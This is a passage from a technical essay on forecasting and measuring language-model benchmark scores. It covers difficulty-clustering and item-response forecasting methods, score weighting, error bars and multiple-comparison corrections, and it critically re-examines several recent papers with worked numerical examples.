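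Wu and Lo also tried a simpler method, Hard-Lift, which takes only the parabola for the hard questions and shifts it up until it meets the benchmark average at the cutoff. Hard-Lift beat the S-curve on MMLU and Persian-QA but not on arithmetic. On those two datasets, a forecaster could have anticipated a rise without modelling the easy questions.

### Was the onset itself a forecast?

Wu and Lo chose each emergence threshold by looking at the full accuracy curve, including the models after the jump. They then used the method to predict the rest of the curve from all the models up to that threshold. A developer whose largest model is at M = 1.5 doesn't know that the next one will do much better. The experiment therefore tested whether the method can predict the shape of a rise that is about to begin, but not when the rise will begin.

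The failed cutoff on MMLU suggests that this matters. Moving the cutoff from 1.5 to 1.3 means stopping at 63% of the threshold compute, which excludes the largest Pythia model. The standard settings then gave a bad forecast. The forecast still worked with degree 3, but a forecaster could not have known which degree to trust.

Wu and Lo also used the full curves to choose the polynomials. They picked an odd degree for easy questions and an even degree for hard ones because both groups had improved after the threshold. A parabola that opens upward always rises eventually, so if scores on hard questions dip for an unrelated reason, such as a weaker model family in the middle of the sample, the method may forecast a jump that doesn't happen.

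In a fair test, the researcher would fix the degrees of the curves and the number of groups in advance and start with a cutoff far below the threshold. At each cutoff, they would sort the questions again, refit the curves and record whether the method forecasts a jump and where. They would then add the next models and repeat the process. The test should include benchmarks that stay flat or improve smoothly, so that the researcher can count false alarms.

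### Clustering-On-Difficulty

Three groups may be too few if scores on different questions improve in many different ways. Clustering-On-Difficulty (COD), a method from researchers at ByteDance, sets the number of groups based on the data. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained nine language models with the same architecture and data, and used the eight smaller ones to predict the scores of the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. The next largest has 12 billion parameters and used about 1/27 as much compute.

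The researchers have each small model answer every question 100 times, do the same with the checkpoints saved just before and after it, and average the three pass rates. This gives each question a vector of pass rates, one for each model size. They set aside questions that no small model solves in any of these attempts.

The next step is to cluster questions with similar vectors using MeanShift, an algorithm that finds dense regions among the points. Xu and colleagues modified it to remove questions too far from the centre of their cluster and to break up clusters with fewer than 10 questions. The modified algorithm then reclusters the leftover questions, repeating the process until nothing changes. On BIG-Bench Hard, about a third of the questions remained unclustered.

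The appendix describes vectors with nine entries, although there are only eight small models. This is probably an error, since Xu and colleagues state that they kept the 70-billion-parameter model out of the clustering. If the ninth entry came from that model, the forecast would not be a fair test.

For each cluster, they fit the curve

accuracy = g + (1 − g) × exp(−a × C^(−b) − c)

where g is the guessing level, a and b control how accuracy rises with compute C, and c sets the ceiling. The next table shows two invented clusters with g = 0, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. They differ only in a, and compute is in multiples of the smallest model's.

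| Compute | Easier cluster (a = 5) | Harder cluster (a = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 26% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 48% |

Both curves approach a ceiling of 90%. The harder cluster's curve would look almost flat to a researcher with results only up to 10 times the smallest model's compute, but sampling 100 answers to each of many questions can reveal its small rise.

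COD keeps a cluster only if a > 1, b > 0.1 and 0 ≤ c < 1. The last condition excludes clusters whose accuracy would level off below about 37% when guessing never succeeds. The remaining clusters form the predictable subset, which contains 53% of the questions in BIG-Bench Hard, 77% in MATH and 94% in MMLU-Pro. The forecast for the subset is the average of its clusters' forecasts, weighted by cluster size.

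Finally, a smooth rising curve converts accuracy on the subset into accuracy on the full benchmark. It must map 0% to 0% and 100% to 100%. Xu and colleagues fit it to results from the small models and from an existing model, Qwen2-72B, which they call an anchor.

### How good was the 70-billion-parameter forecast?

The average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55 percentage points. The table compares this error with those of older methods and of versions of COD that lack one component. The last row is a simple check that takes Qwen2-72B's score on each benchmark as the forecast for the new model, using the scores that Xu and colleagues list.

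| Method | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| COD | 1.55 | 2.68 |
| COD with ordinary MeanShift | 2.51 | 4.90 |
| COD without removing clusters that scale poorly | 2.61 | 5.33 |
| COD without the anchor model | 2.65 | 4.98 |
| One exponential curve per benchmark | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Exponential curve fitted to pass rates | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Several power laws joined together | 5.17 | 13.05 |
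| Training loss as an intermediate step | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| Qwen2-72B's score as the forecast | 2.62 | 5.96 |

Copying the score of an existing model of about the same size would have beaten every older method and done about as well as COD without the anchor. Much of COD's advantage therefore comes from combining its own forecast with information about a model comparable to the target. The anchor did not help the older methods as much. Adding it to the single exponential curve reduced the average error only from 3.10 to 3.08.

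The loss-based method first predicts a model's loss and then converts it into a score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that it isn't obvious which loss to use for programming tasks or exact-match answers.

COD did better than all the older methods on only four of the eight benchmarks, but it was the only method without a large error on any of them. On BIG-Bench Hard, leaving the guessing level out of the formula raised the error from 0.47 to 11.65 points.

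All these figures are for one large model, and Xu and colleagues compared their design choices on the same eight scores, so the error of 1.55 points may be slightly too low. The average error was larger in two further tests. It was 2.18 points after the researchers trained the models further on high-quality text, and 3.11 points over seven benchmarks for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token. For the mixture-of-experts model, the single exponential curve had a larger average error (3.95 points) but a slightly smaller worst error (7.86 against 8.11).

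### An error in the variance term

Xu and colleagues support the clustering with a theorem about why questions in a group should be similar, but one of its terms is wrong. Suppose the model's loss on the correct answer to a question is L, so that the chance of producing that answer is e^(−L). Let m be the mean loss over a group of questions and v the variance. The average chance of success is higher than e^(−m), and a Taylor expansion around m shows by how much:

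e^(−L) ≈ e^(−m) × [1 − (L − m) + (L − m)² / 2]

Averaging over the questions removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The squared term averages to v/2, so

average success rate ≈ e^(−m) × (1 + v/2)

The theorem instead has e^(−m) + v/(2m). The following table compares the two expressions for groups in which half of the questions have one loss and the other half have another.

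| Losses | True average | e^(−m) × (1 + v/2) | e^(−m) + v/(2m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| 1 and 3 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 38.5% |
| 4 and 6 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10.7% |

The theorem's correction is e^m/m times the right one, where m is the mean loss, so it is always at least 2.7 times as large as it should be. The proof relies on a lemma about the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means of a set of numbers. Here those numbers are success rates, but the theorem uses the mean and variance of the losses instead of those of the success rates.

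The forecasts don't use this correction, which disappears in both versions when all the losses in a group are equal. Grouping similar questions therefore still makes sense, but the requirement for how similar they must be is different. Xu and colleagues say the approximation is good when v is much smaller than m², but v has to be small in absolute terms. With a mean loss of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, v is 4, which is only 4% of m², yet the correction would triple the predicted success rate.

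This affects the hardest clusters most, because COD measures similarity by pass rates. If a model solves one question 0.01% of the time and another 1% of the time, the pass rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the losses are 9.2 and 4.6. COD can separate such questions only if the larger models among the eight have clearly different pass rates on them.

### Item Response Scaling Laws

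Truong and colleagues go from groups to single questions. Their Item Response Scaling Laws (IRSL) use the finding that ability rises roughly in a straight line with log compute. Each question j already has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, estimated from other models. For a new series of models, the forecast is

θ = u + w × log(compute)

predicted score = average of σ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)) over all questions

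The second line is the mean of the item curves described earlier. Only u and w are specific to the new series, so a forecaster estimates two numbers instead of a new curve for each benchmark.

For example, suppose three small models have abilities of −4, −3 and −2, with each one-point gain taking ten times as much compute. On a test where every question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, they should score 2%, 5% and 12%. If the trend continued, a model with a thousand times as much compute as the best of them would have an ability of 1 and score 73%. The forecaster can measure the small models' abilities on easier questions, where their scores are well above zero.

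The preferred version, Beta-IRT, uses the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of recording each answer as right or wrong. In a simulation with the one-parameter model, it recovered question difficulties almost perfectly from two test-takers, while the version based on right and wrong answers needed at least 64. Beta-IRT's advantage is probably smaller on real data, because the simulation supplied the true success probabilities with very little noise.

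The main experiment covers 6,612 saved models and 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model was trained on one of 25 mixtures of text and has between 4 million and 1 billion parameters. Truong and colleagues used the models from five mixtures to estimate the question parameters. For models from the other 20, they measured ability with only 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each question to be informative at the current ability estimate.

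The reported 99.9% reduction is based on using 50 questions out of 37,682. With ten benchmarks the total is 500 questions, so the reduction is closer to 98.7%. Neither figure counts the initial calibration, which requires responses from the models in the first five mixtures.

Truong and colleagues wanted to predict which mixture would produce the best model with 1 billion parameters, so they report decision accuracy, the share of pairs of mixtures that the forecast puts in the right order. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. This result isn't comparable with COD's error of 1.55 points, because a forecast that is 10 points too low for every mixture would still have a decision accuracy of 100%.

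IRSL ranked the mixtures more reliably than the traditional method on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA. On ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, it only matched a traditional forecast that also used the probability of the correct answer. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no useful trend.

Truong and colleagues attribute these failures to questions that are too alike. The standard deviation of difficulty is 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC-Challenge. Similar difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because a test whose questions all have the same difficulty measures ability very precisely near that difficulty. Low discrimination, or a mismatch between the questions' difficulty and the models' ability, would also explain why each BoolQ question provides so little information.

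Abilities measured on one set of questions can also predict scores on a harder set. Using only the models' ARC-Easy results, Truong and colleagues closely predicted how a series of models would improve on ARC-Challenge. The abilities estimated from the two tests had a correlation of 0.99. This is evidence that the method works for new models on known questions. It doesn't show that the method can predict scores on new questions, because the difficulty estimates for ARC-Challenge came from other models' earlier answers to the same questions.

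### Questions that no small model solves

Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 200 of which no small model ever solves. A forecaster correctly predicts that a large model will solve 75% of the other 800. The total score will be 60% if the model solves none of the 200 and 70% if it solves half of them. The three methods make different assumptions about those 200 questions.

| Method | Assumption about the unsolved questions | What would make it fail |
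|---|---|---|
| Slice-and-Sandwich | The correct option's probability follows a parabola and will rise | The small models have not reached the turning point, or the dip has another cause |
| COD | The full score keeps the same relation to the subset's score | The new model is unusually strong or weak on the excluded questions |
| IRSL | Difficulties estimated from other models still apply | Ability stops rising steadily with log compute, or the new models find different questions hard |

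Slice-and-Sandwich needs a continuous score. For multiple-choice questions, it can use the probability of the correct option, which changes even on questions that small models always get wrong. Wu and Lo tried to extend their analysis to a word-unscrambling task, where the model writes its answer. Token edit distance didn't separate easy questions from hard ones. A measure of text similarity did, but it correlated too weakly with exact-match accuracy to be useful for forecasting.

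COD's assumption matters most on MATH, where many difficult questions fall outside the predictable subset. Removing Qwen2-72B as an anchor raises the prediction error on MATH from 0.79 to 3.99 points. The small models never reach the part of the curve where the excluded questions begin to contribute, so estimating that part requires a larger existing model. A developer training a model more capable than every available anchor would not have such a model to use.

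With right-or-wrong data, IRSL cannot estimate a finite difficulty for a question that no model answered correctly. Using probabilities instead avoids this, but estimates remain uncertain for questions far above the calibrating models' ability. An error in a question's difficulty changes the forecast of how much compute a model needs to solve it. In a smaller experiment on repeated attempts, Truong and colleagues removed questions with extremely low success rates, so the forecasts there leave out the questions that matter most after many attempts.

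With more attempts, a model can solve some questions it previously failed. If its success rate on a question is 0.1%, it has about a 90% chance of giving no correct answer in 100 attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which keeps sampling until an answer passes, up to a limit such as 100,000 attempts. If the first success comes on attempt 2,000, the estimated success rate is 0.05%.

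Hu and colleagues found steady improvement at success rates around one in 100,000, where ordinary tests would record only zeros. They forecast the code-generation score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters to within 0.05%. PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, because guessing soon produces a correct answer. Xu and colleagues expect such question-by-question methods to do better than COD when the target model has only about 10 billion parameters, because the small models are then too weak for reliable clustering.

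Hints are a newer alternative. van Adrichem and colleagues show the model part of a correct solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. More help raises the score smoothly, even for models that score near zero on their own. They fit one formula to all the results:

accuracy = low + (high − low) × σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃)

H is the amount of help, and a separate floor keeps the prediction from falling too low. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark. A forecast based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs came within 3 points of the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much compute. The larger model scored 25.9%, and a standard curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

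Across GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points with a simple S-curve to 4.3. The study doesn't compare hints with COD or IRSL. The GSM8K forecasts also needed several training runs for most model sizes. With the stronger model's help, their average error was 3.3 points using all the runs and 10.2 using only one per size. The method needs correct worked solutions or a stronger model to provide the help, and these may not exist for questions at the limit of what AI can do.

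## Weighting, error bars and a reporting format

Combining difficulty groups into one score requires weighting them, and the choice of weights can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose model A solves 95% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, while model B solves 90% and 40%. Model A scores higher overall only if easy items get more than 80% of the weight.

| Share of easy items | Model A | Model B | Leader |
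|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 85% | A |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | tie |
| 50% | 57.5% | 65% | B |

Model A leads whenever easy items make up more than 80% of the test. This threshold is worth reporting because readers who know what they need a model for can then judge whether their own share of easy tasks is above or below it.

Such reversals happen with real models. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) split a benchmark that tests whether models follow format instructions into equal groups of easy, hard and expert questions, and found that two models swapped ranks between groups. The mix of subjects has a similar effect. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew 1,000-item tests from a large pool under four sampling rules, 100 times each. Individual pairs of models could change order even when the leaderboard kept its overall structure.

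Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose reporting a single number, Harmony, beside accuracy. It runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to be high when the average represents all parts of a benchmark well. They weight each part by its size and by how close its score is to the average, then measure how evenly the weights are spread. Harmony works poorly for two difficulty groups of equal size, because both are always equally far from the average. It is 1 whether their scores are 60% and 55% or 95% and 20%, so the group scores themselves are more informative.

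### Simpson's paradox needs different item mixes

A and B took the same items and each won one group, so their results are not an example of Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes the paradox as one model being better in every case but worse overall. That can happen only when the two models face different mixes of items, because on shared items a model that wins every group also wins the average under any set of weights.

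A change of benchmark version can cause this. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* comes with a 50-problem expansion of AIME24, the 30-problem 2024 edition of the AIME mathematics contest. Suppose that the original has 20 easy and 10 hard problems and that all 20 additions are hard. Suppose also that a company tests its older model on the original and its newer one on the expansion. The easy/hard split and the results below are invented.

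| | Easy items | Hard items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 30 items | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Newer model, 50 items | 19 of 20 (95%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |

The newer model is better on both groups, yet its total is 11 points lower. With the original mix of two easy items for every hard one, it would score 73%. If a new version of the benchmark drops hard items instead, a chart of scores by release date can show a jump even when no model has improved. The safest remedy is to score every model on the items that both versions share.

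### Measuring how uneven a benchmark is

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* treats a benchmark as a distribution of items along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. It compares this distribution with a target, such as an even spread, by calculating the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match the target. This is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which the paper calls the difficulty distribution mismatch.

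Suppose five items have difficulties 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. An even spread would put them at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The items would have to move by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, so the mismatch is the average of these distances, 0.22.

The mismatch limits how far a benchmark can distort the comparison between two models:

|lead on the benchmark − lead under the target mix| ≤ L × mismatch

Here L is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes along the scale. Suppose A's lead over B falls in a straight line from +5 points at difficulty 0 to −20 points at difficulty 1, so that L is 25 points. If items are spread evenly along the scale, A trails by 7.5 points. A benchmark with 90% of its items at difficulty 0 and 10% at difficulty 1 has a mismatch of 0.41, so its result can differ from −7.5 by at most 10.25 points. A leads by 2.5 points on this benchmark, a difference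 of 10 points from the evenly spread result.

The two models' ranking can't reverse unless L × mismatch is at least as large as the lead under the target mix. For A and B, that requires a mismatch of at least 0.30. But L is rarely known. If A's lead fell by the same 25 points within a tenth of the scale, L would be 250 points and the guarantee would be ten times weaker.

The paper's second measure is the maximum gap, the longest stretch of the difficulty scale without an item. Suppose a model improves only on difficulties within some interval. If that interval is wider than the maximum gap, it must contain at least one item, so enough repeated runs will reveal the improvement. Otherwise, the interval may fall entirely between two items, and then no number of runs can reveal it.

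This result concerns a rather artificial worst case. An improvement that stops exactly at the edges of a gap is impossible under the Rasch model, which the paper uses to estimate difficulty. If ability follows that model, a benchmark with a gap can still detect improvement, but less precisely.

The researchers computed both measures for 25 benchmarks, using an even spread as the target. Ten benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight had a maximum gap of at least 0.10.

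| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Maximum gap | Five largest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.127 |

Large benchmarks can be very uneven without having wide gaps, while AIME24 is fairly even but has gaps covering half the scale. The largest mismatch among the 25 benchmarks, ScienceQA's, is below 0.30, so none of them would reverse the order of A and B relative to an even spread.

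### Filling the gaps

The researchers developed BenchFill to fill gaps in difficulty. A language model rewrites existing items near a gap, aiming for a difficulty at the gap's midpoint. Another model checks the answer, and the models from the original analysis attempt the new item so that BenchFill can estimate its difficulty. Each round starts from the good candidates of the previous one, for up to eight rounds. People review the best candidate before it enters the benchmark.

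Adding three new items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Placing the items exactly at the midpoints of the gaps would have reduced it by 35%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 18%.

The new items' estimated difficulties were within 0.005 of the target on average, but their true difficulties are probably further from it. BenchFill examines up to 128 candidates per gap and keeps the one whose estimated difficulty is closest to the target. Because the estimates are noisy, some of that closeness will be luck, just as items sorted by noisy results look more extreme than they are. Fresh runs on the chosen items would give a fairer figure. These results also cover only the items' difficulty. It would take a separate experiment to show that a filled benchmark detects progress the original missed.

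### Should every difficulty count equally?

The paper argues for weighting all difficulty levels evenly when nobody knows which ones matter most. Suppose one model leads another by an average of 5 points across the scale, but we don't know where the lead is concentrated. Any uneven weighting gives some region less weight than even weighting does, and if the lead lies mostly in that region, the measured lead will shrink. The paper proves that only even weighting preserves the full 5 points in the worst case.

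However, the proof assumes a particular scale. The "average of 5 points" weights every part of that scale equally. Stretching one end of the scale changes both the average and what counts as "even".

The weight given to hard items depends on whether difficulty is measured by failure rate or on the Rasch scale. If all the models have an ability of 0, failure rates from 1% to 99% correspond to Rasch difficulties from −4.6 to 4.6. Spreading the weight evenly over those failure rates puts 9% of it on items that more than 90% of models fail. Spreading it evenly over the Rasch difficulties puts 26% on the same items. Both scales rank the items identically, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

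The paper also rescales each benchmark so that its easiest item is at 0 and its hardest at 1, which lets a single extreme item change the result a lot. For example, 100 items spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 4 have a mismatch near zero. Adding one item of difficulty 8 squeezes the other 100 into the lower half of the scale and raises the mismatch to about 0.25, more than for any of the 25 real benchmarks. The added item might appear that difficult only because its answer key is wrong.

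Some practical evidence supports evening out the weights. In one study, researchers removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to make each one more even, then compared each benchmark's ranking of models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while removing items at random left it at about 0.90. But about 60% of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math.

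Weighting the difficulty scale evenly is a reasonable convention if the report names the scale. When the intended use is known, weights that match its mix of difficulties are better. A company that wants a model for routine support questions has little reason to give the hardest tenth of the scale a tenth of the weight.

### How uncertain is a group's score?

Splitting a benchmark leaves fewer items in each group and therefore more noise. If a group has n unrelated items and a model solves a share p of them in one run, the standard error is

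SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

At 18% accuracy, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points with 50 items and 2.1 points with 350. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so a score of 18% on 50 items is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 29%.

For a weighted total, the errors combine as

SE of total = √(w₁² SE₁² + w₂² SE₂² + …)

Suppose a model solves 90% of 450 easy items and 18% of 50 hard ones. With the benchmark's 90/10 mix, its total is 82.8% with a standard error of 1.4 points. Weighting the two groups equally lowers the total to 54% and doubles the standard error to 2.8 points, because the 50 hard items now carry half the weight. A developer who intends to weight hard items heavily therefore needs to write more of them.

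The formula for a group's standard error is unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model solves none of 50 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 6% would also solve none about one time in twenty. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and putting the standard error in parentheses under each score, as other sciences do. This matters more for group scores than for totals, because readers can't guess how many questions a group contains.

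### Repeated runs

Running a model several times on each item reduces some of the noise. Miller splits the variance of a score, for n items and K runs per item, into two parts:

variance = (variance between items + average variance within items / K) / n

More runs reduce only the second part. For the 50 hard items with an average success rate of 18%, ten runs cut the standard error from 5.4 points to 1.7 if the model has an 18% chance on every item. If it always solves the same nine items and never solves the other 41, extra runs don't reduce the standard error.

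In the second case, whether the score is uncertain depends on the claim. Sarkar and Baichoo distinguish a fixed list of questions from fresh questions drawn from a larger population. The model's score on these 50 items is exactly 18%, with no error. A claim about its ability on hard problems in general still needs the standard error of 5.4 points.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would answer correctly 40% of the time always gets it wrong. In his example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this triples the variance between items, which more runs cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature would also push items toward the extremes of any difficulty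 ranking based on pass rates.

### Paired comparisons

When two models answer the same items, an analyst can calculate the difference on each item and take the standard error of those differences. This removes the noise from items that are easy or hard for both models. In terms of the models' separate standard errors and the correlation r between their item scores,

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

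*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares pairs of models on many benchmarks. For two typical models on the 164 problems of HumanEval, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 points without pairing or repeated runs, 8 points with either, and between 2 and 4 points with both.

Pairing helps less within a difficulty group. Two models' results correlate mostly because some items are harder than others, and sorting by difficulty has already removed much of that variation. Under the Rasch model, results on equally difficult items are independent, so r is zero and pairing doesn't help. Wang's rule of thumb for whole benchmarks is that a paired difference has about the same standard error as one model's score. For 50 hard items and a score of 18%, that would make differences above about 11 points significant. If pairing doesn't help, the threshold is about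 15 points.

### Related items

All these formulas assume that items are independent. Several questions about the same passage, or translations of one question, tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than their number suggests. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which add the products of the deviations of related items:

SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum over related pairs of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

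where sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and each pair counts twice, once in each order. He calculated the correction for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Source of related items | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | several questions per passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | one question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
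| RACE-H | several questions per passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A question may be easy in English and hard in Swahili, so its translations can end up in different difficulty groups. The errors of those groups are then correlated, and the formula for the error of a weighted total no longer holds. One solution is to redraw whole clusters at random many times, recalculate every group score and the total each time, and use the spread of the results to estimate the errors. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for paired and clustered comparisons that works from a table of items instead of final scores.

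### False alarms from looking at many groups

If two models are equally good everywhere, a test at the 5% level will find a significant difference in one difficulty group out of 20, on average. With five independent groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Comparing every pair of models makes false alarms much more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Ten models therefore make 45 pairs, which means 225 tests across five difficulty groups. About 11 of those tests would be false alarms if no real differences existed.

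The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than q × (its rank) / m, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings. Here q is the share of findings that the analyst will tolerate being false, on average. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.03, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.60. Three are below 0.05, but with q = 0.05 the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first result counts as a finding.

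*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tests a more elaborate method called JANUS. JANUS looks for yes-or-no properties of the items, such as whether a question is long, that are associated with more errors. It shuffles the yes-or-no labels among the items to find out how large a difference luck can produce. It reports a property only if the difference also appears, in the same direction and by at least 10 points, on items set aside for checking.

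Benjamini–Hochberg, the simpler correction, did at least as well as JANUS. On 160 questions with planted difficulty, JANUS and Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.10 confirmed the same six properties. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that any finding would be false, JANUS still confirmed at least one finding in 8.5% of trials in the setting based on the LongBench v2 benchmark, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same final check.

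In simulations with 115 to 160 items in total, JANUS detected a true 15-point difference between two halves of the items less than 10% of the time. It reached an 80% detection rate only when the difference was about 36 points or more. Finding no difference between groups in a test of that size is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

An analyst who names one group in advance, such as the hardest fifth, can test it without correcting for multiple comparisons. Picking the point where a scaling curve seems to turn upward, after looking at the whole curve, requires a confidence band that covers all the points at once. Sarkar and Baichoo explain that separate intervals for each point don't account for a choice made after seeing them all.

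### Groups that are nearly all solved

Once models solve nearly every item in a group, the remaining differences come mostly from lapses and faulty items. Deleting such a group changes the headline score more than it changes the evidence that one model is better. Suppose two models solve the same 300 easy items on a 500-item benchmark, and one solves ten more of the other 200 items. Its lead is 2 points on the full benchmark and 5 points on those 200 items, but both leads come from the same ten items, and the standard error grows by almost the same factor as the lead. It is better to keep the group in the table and mark it as saturated.

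To tell strong models apart, a tester can give them harder items. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapt the choice of items to each model, as some computerised school exams do for students. They first estimated the difficulty b and discrimination a of every item on six benchmarks from the results of 102 models. To test a new model, their method repeats three steps:

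1. Estimate the model's ability θ from its answers so far.
2. Choose the unused item with the most information about that ability, a² × p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success.
3. Record the answer and update the estimate, until the model has answered a set number of items.

An item gives the most information about a model's ability when its difficulty matches that ability, so stronger models get harder items. The result is an ability estimate instead of a percentage of correct answers.

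They tried this on checkpoints saved throughout the training of six models. Over the last 30% of training, the open model OLMo2-7B's accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items showed no clear trend, but its ability estimated from 500 selected items kept rising. The method also avoids items with low discrimination, which often have wrong labels. When it selected 100 MMLU items, an average of 0.01 were mislabelled, compared with 0.75 in a random selection.

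The method can't separate items that none of the 102 models solved, because those items all get the same maximum difficulty. A model stronger than every model in the reference set soon reaches these items, and its ability estimate then becomes unreliable until someone refits the difficulties with newer models. Adaptive selection is also unsuited to drawing group curves, because each model answers different items.

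*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether a newer model's transcripts (the full records of its work) on saturated items can predict its ability on harder ones. It counts an item as saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year all answer it correctly. The researchers used only transcripts from saturated items that the newer model had solved.

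The best method had a language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which came from the more capable model. Across 16 newer models, its squared error was about a fifth of the baseline's. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using features such as their length, did not reliably beat the baseline.

That baseline is weak, however, because it gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which amounts to assuming no progress. A forecast that continued the recent trend would be a harder test. The method also failed when models changed most. Calibrated on models from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. So transcripts can help rank models that work in similar ways, but they are a poor way to anticipate a sudden change.

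### Solving more tasks or solving them more reliably

An average over repeated runs can rise because a model solves new tasks or because it solves the same tasks more often. Two models can both score 40% if one solves 40% of the tasks every time and the other solves 80% of them half the time. With five attempts per task, the first still solves 40%, while the second solves about 78%. If the concern is misuse by someone who can keep trying, the second model is more capable.

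McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, separate these effects. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its researchers ran each model five times per task under each test condition and defined three quantities:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs.
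- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens it needs to solve those tasks.

The table compares newer models with older ones, for releases between April 2025 and April 2026. "Unclear" means the difference between easy and hard tasks was not statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Greater reach? | Mainly on hard tasks? | Greater reliability? | Mainly on hard tasks? |
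|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs (hacking exercises) | 71 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 100 | yes | unclear | yes | unclear |
| FrontierMath | 12 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | yes | unclear | yes | unclear |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | yes | unclear | no | no |

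Reach grew on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, while efficiency improved on only four. The FrontierMath result rests on just 12 tasks.

Measured reliability is biased upward because it counts only tasks on which the model did well. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of many tasks. In five runs, it will solve about 26% of them at least twice. If only those tasks count, its measured reliability will average 45%. Using some runs to decide which tasks are within reach and the others to measure reliability would remove this bias. Reliability can also fall when a model improves enough to solve hard tasks some of the time. The researchers checked for a similar problem in their efficiency results by looking only at tasks within every model's reach, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

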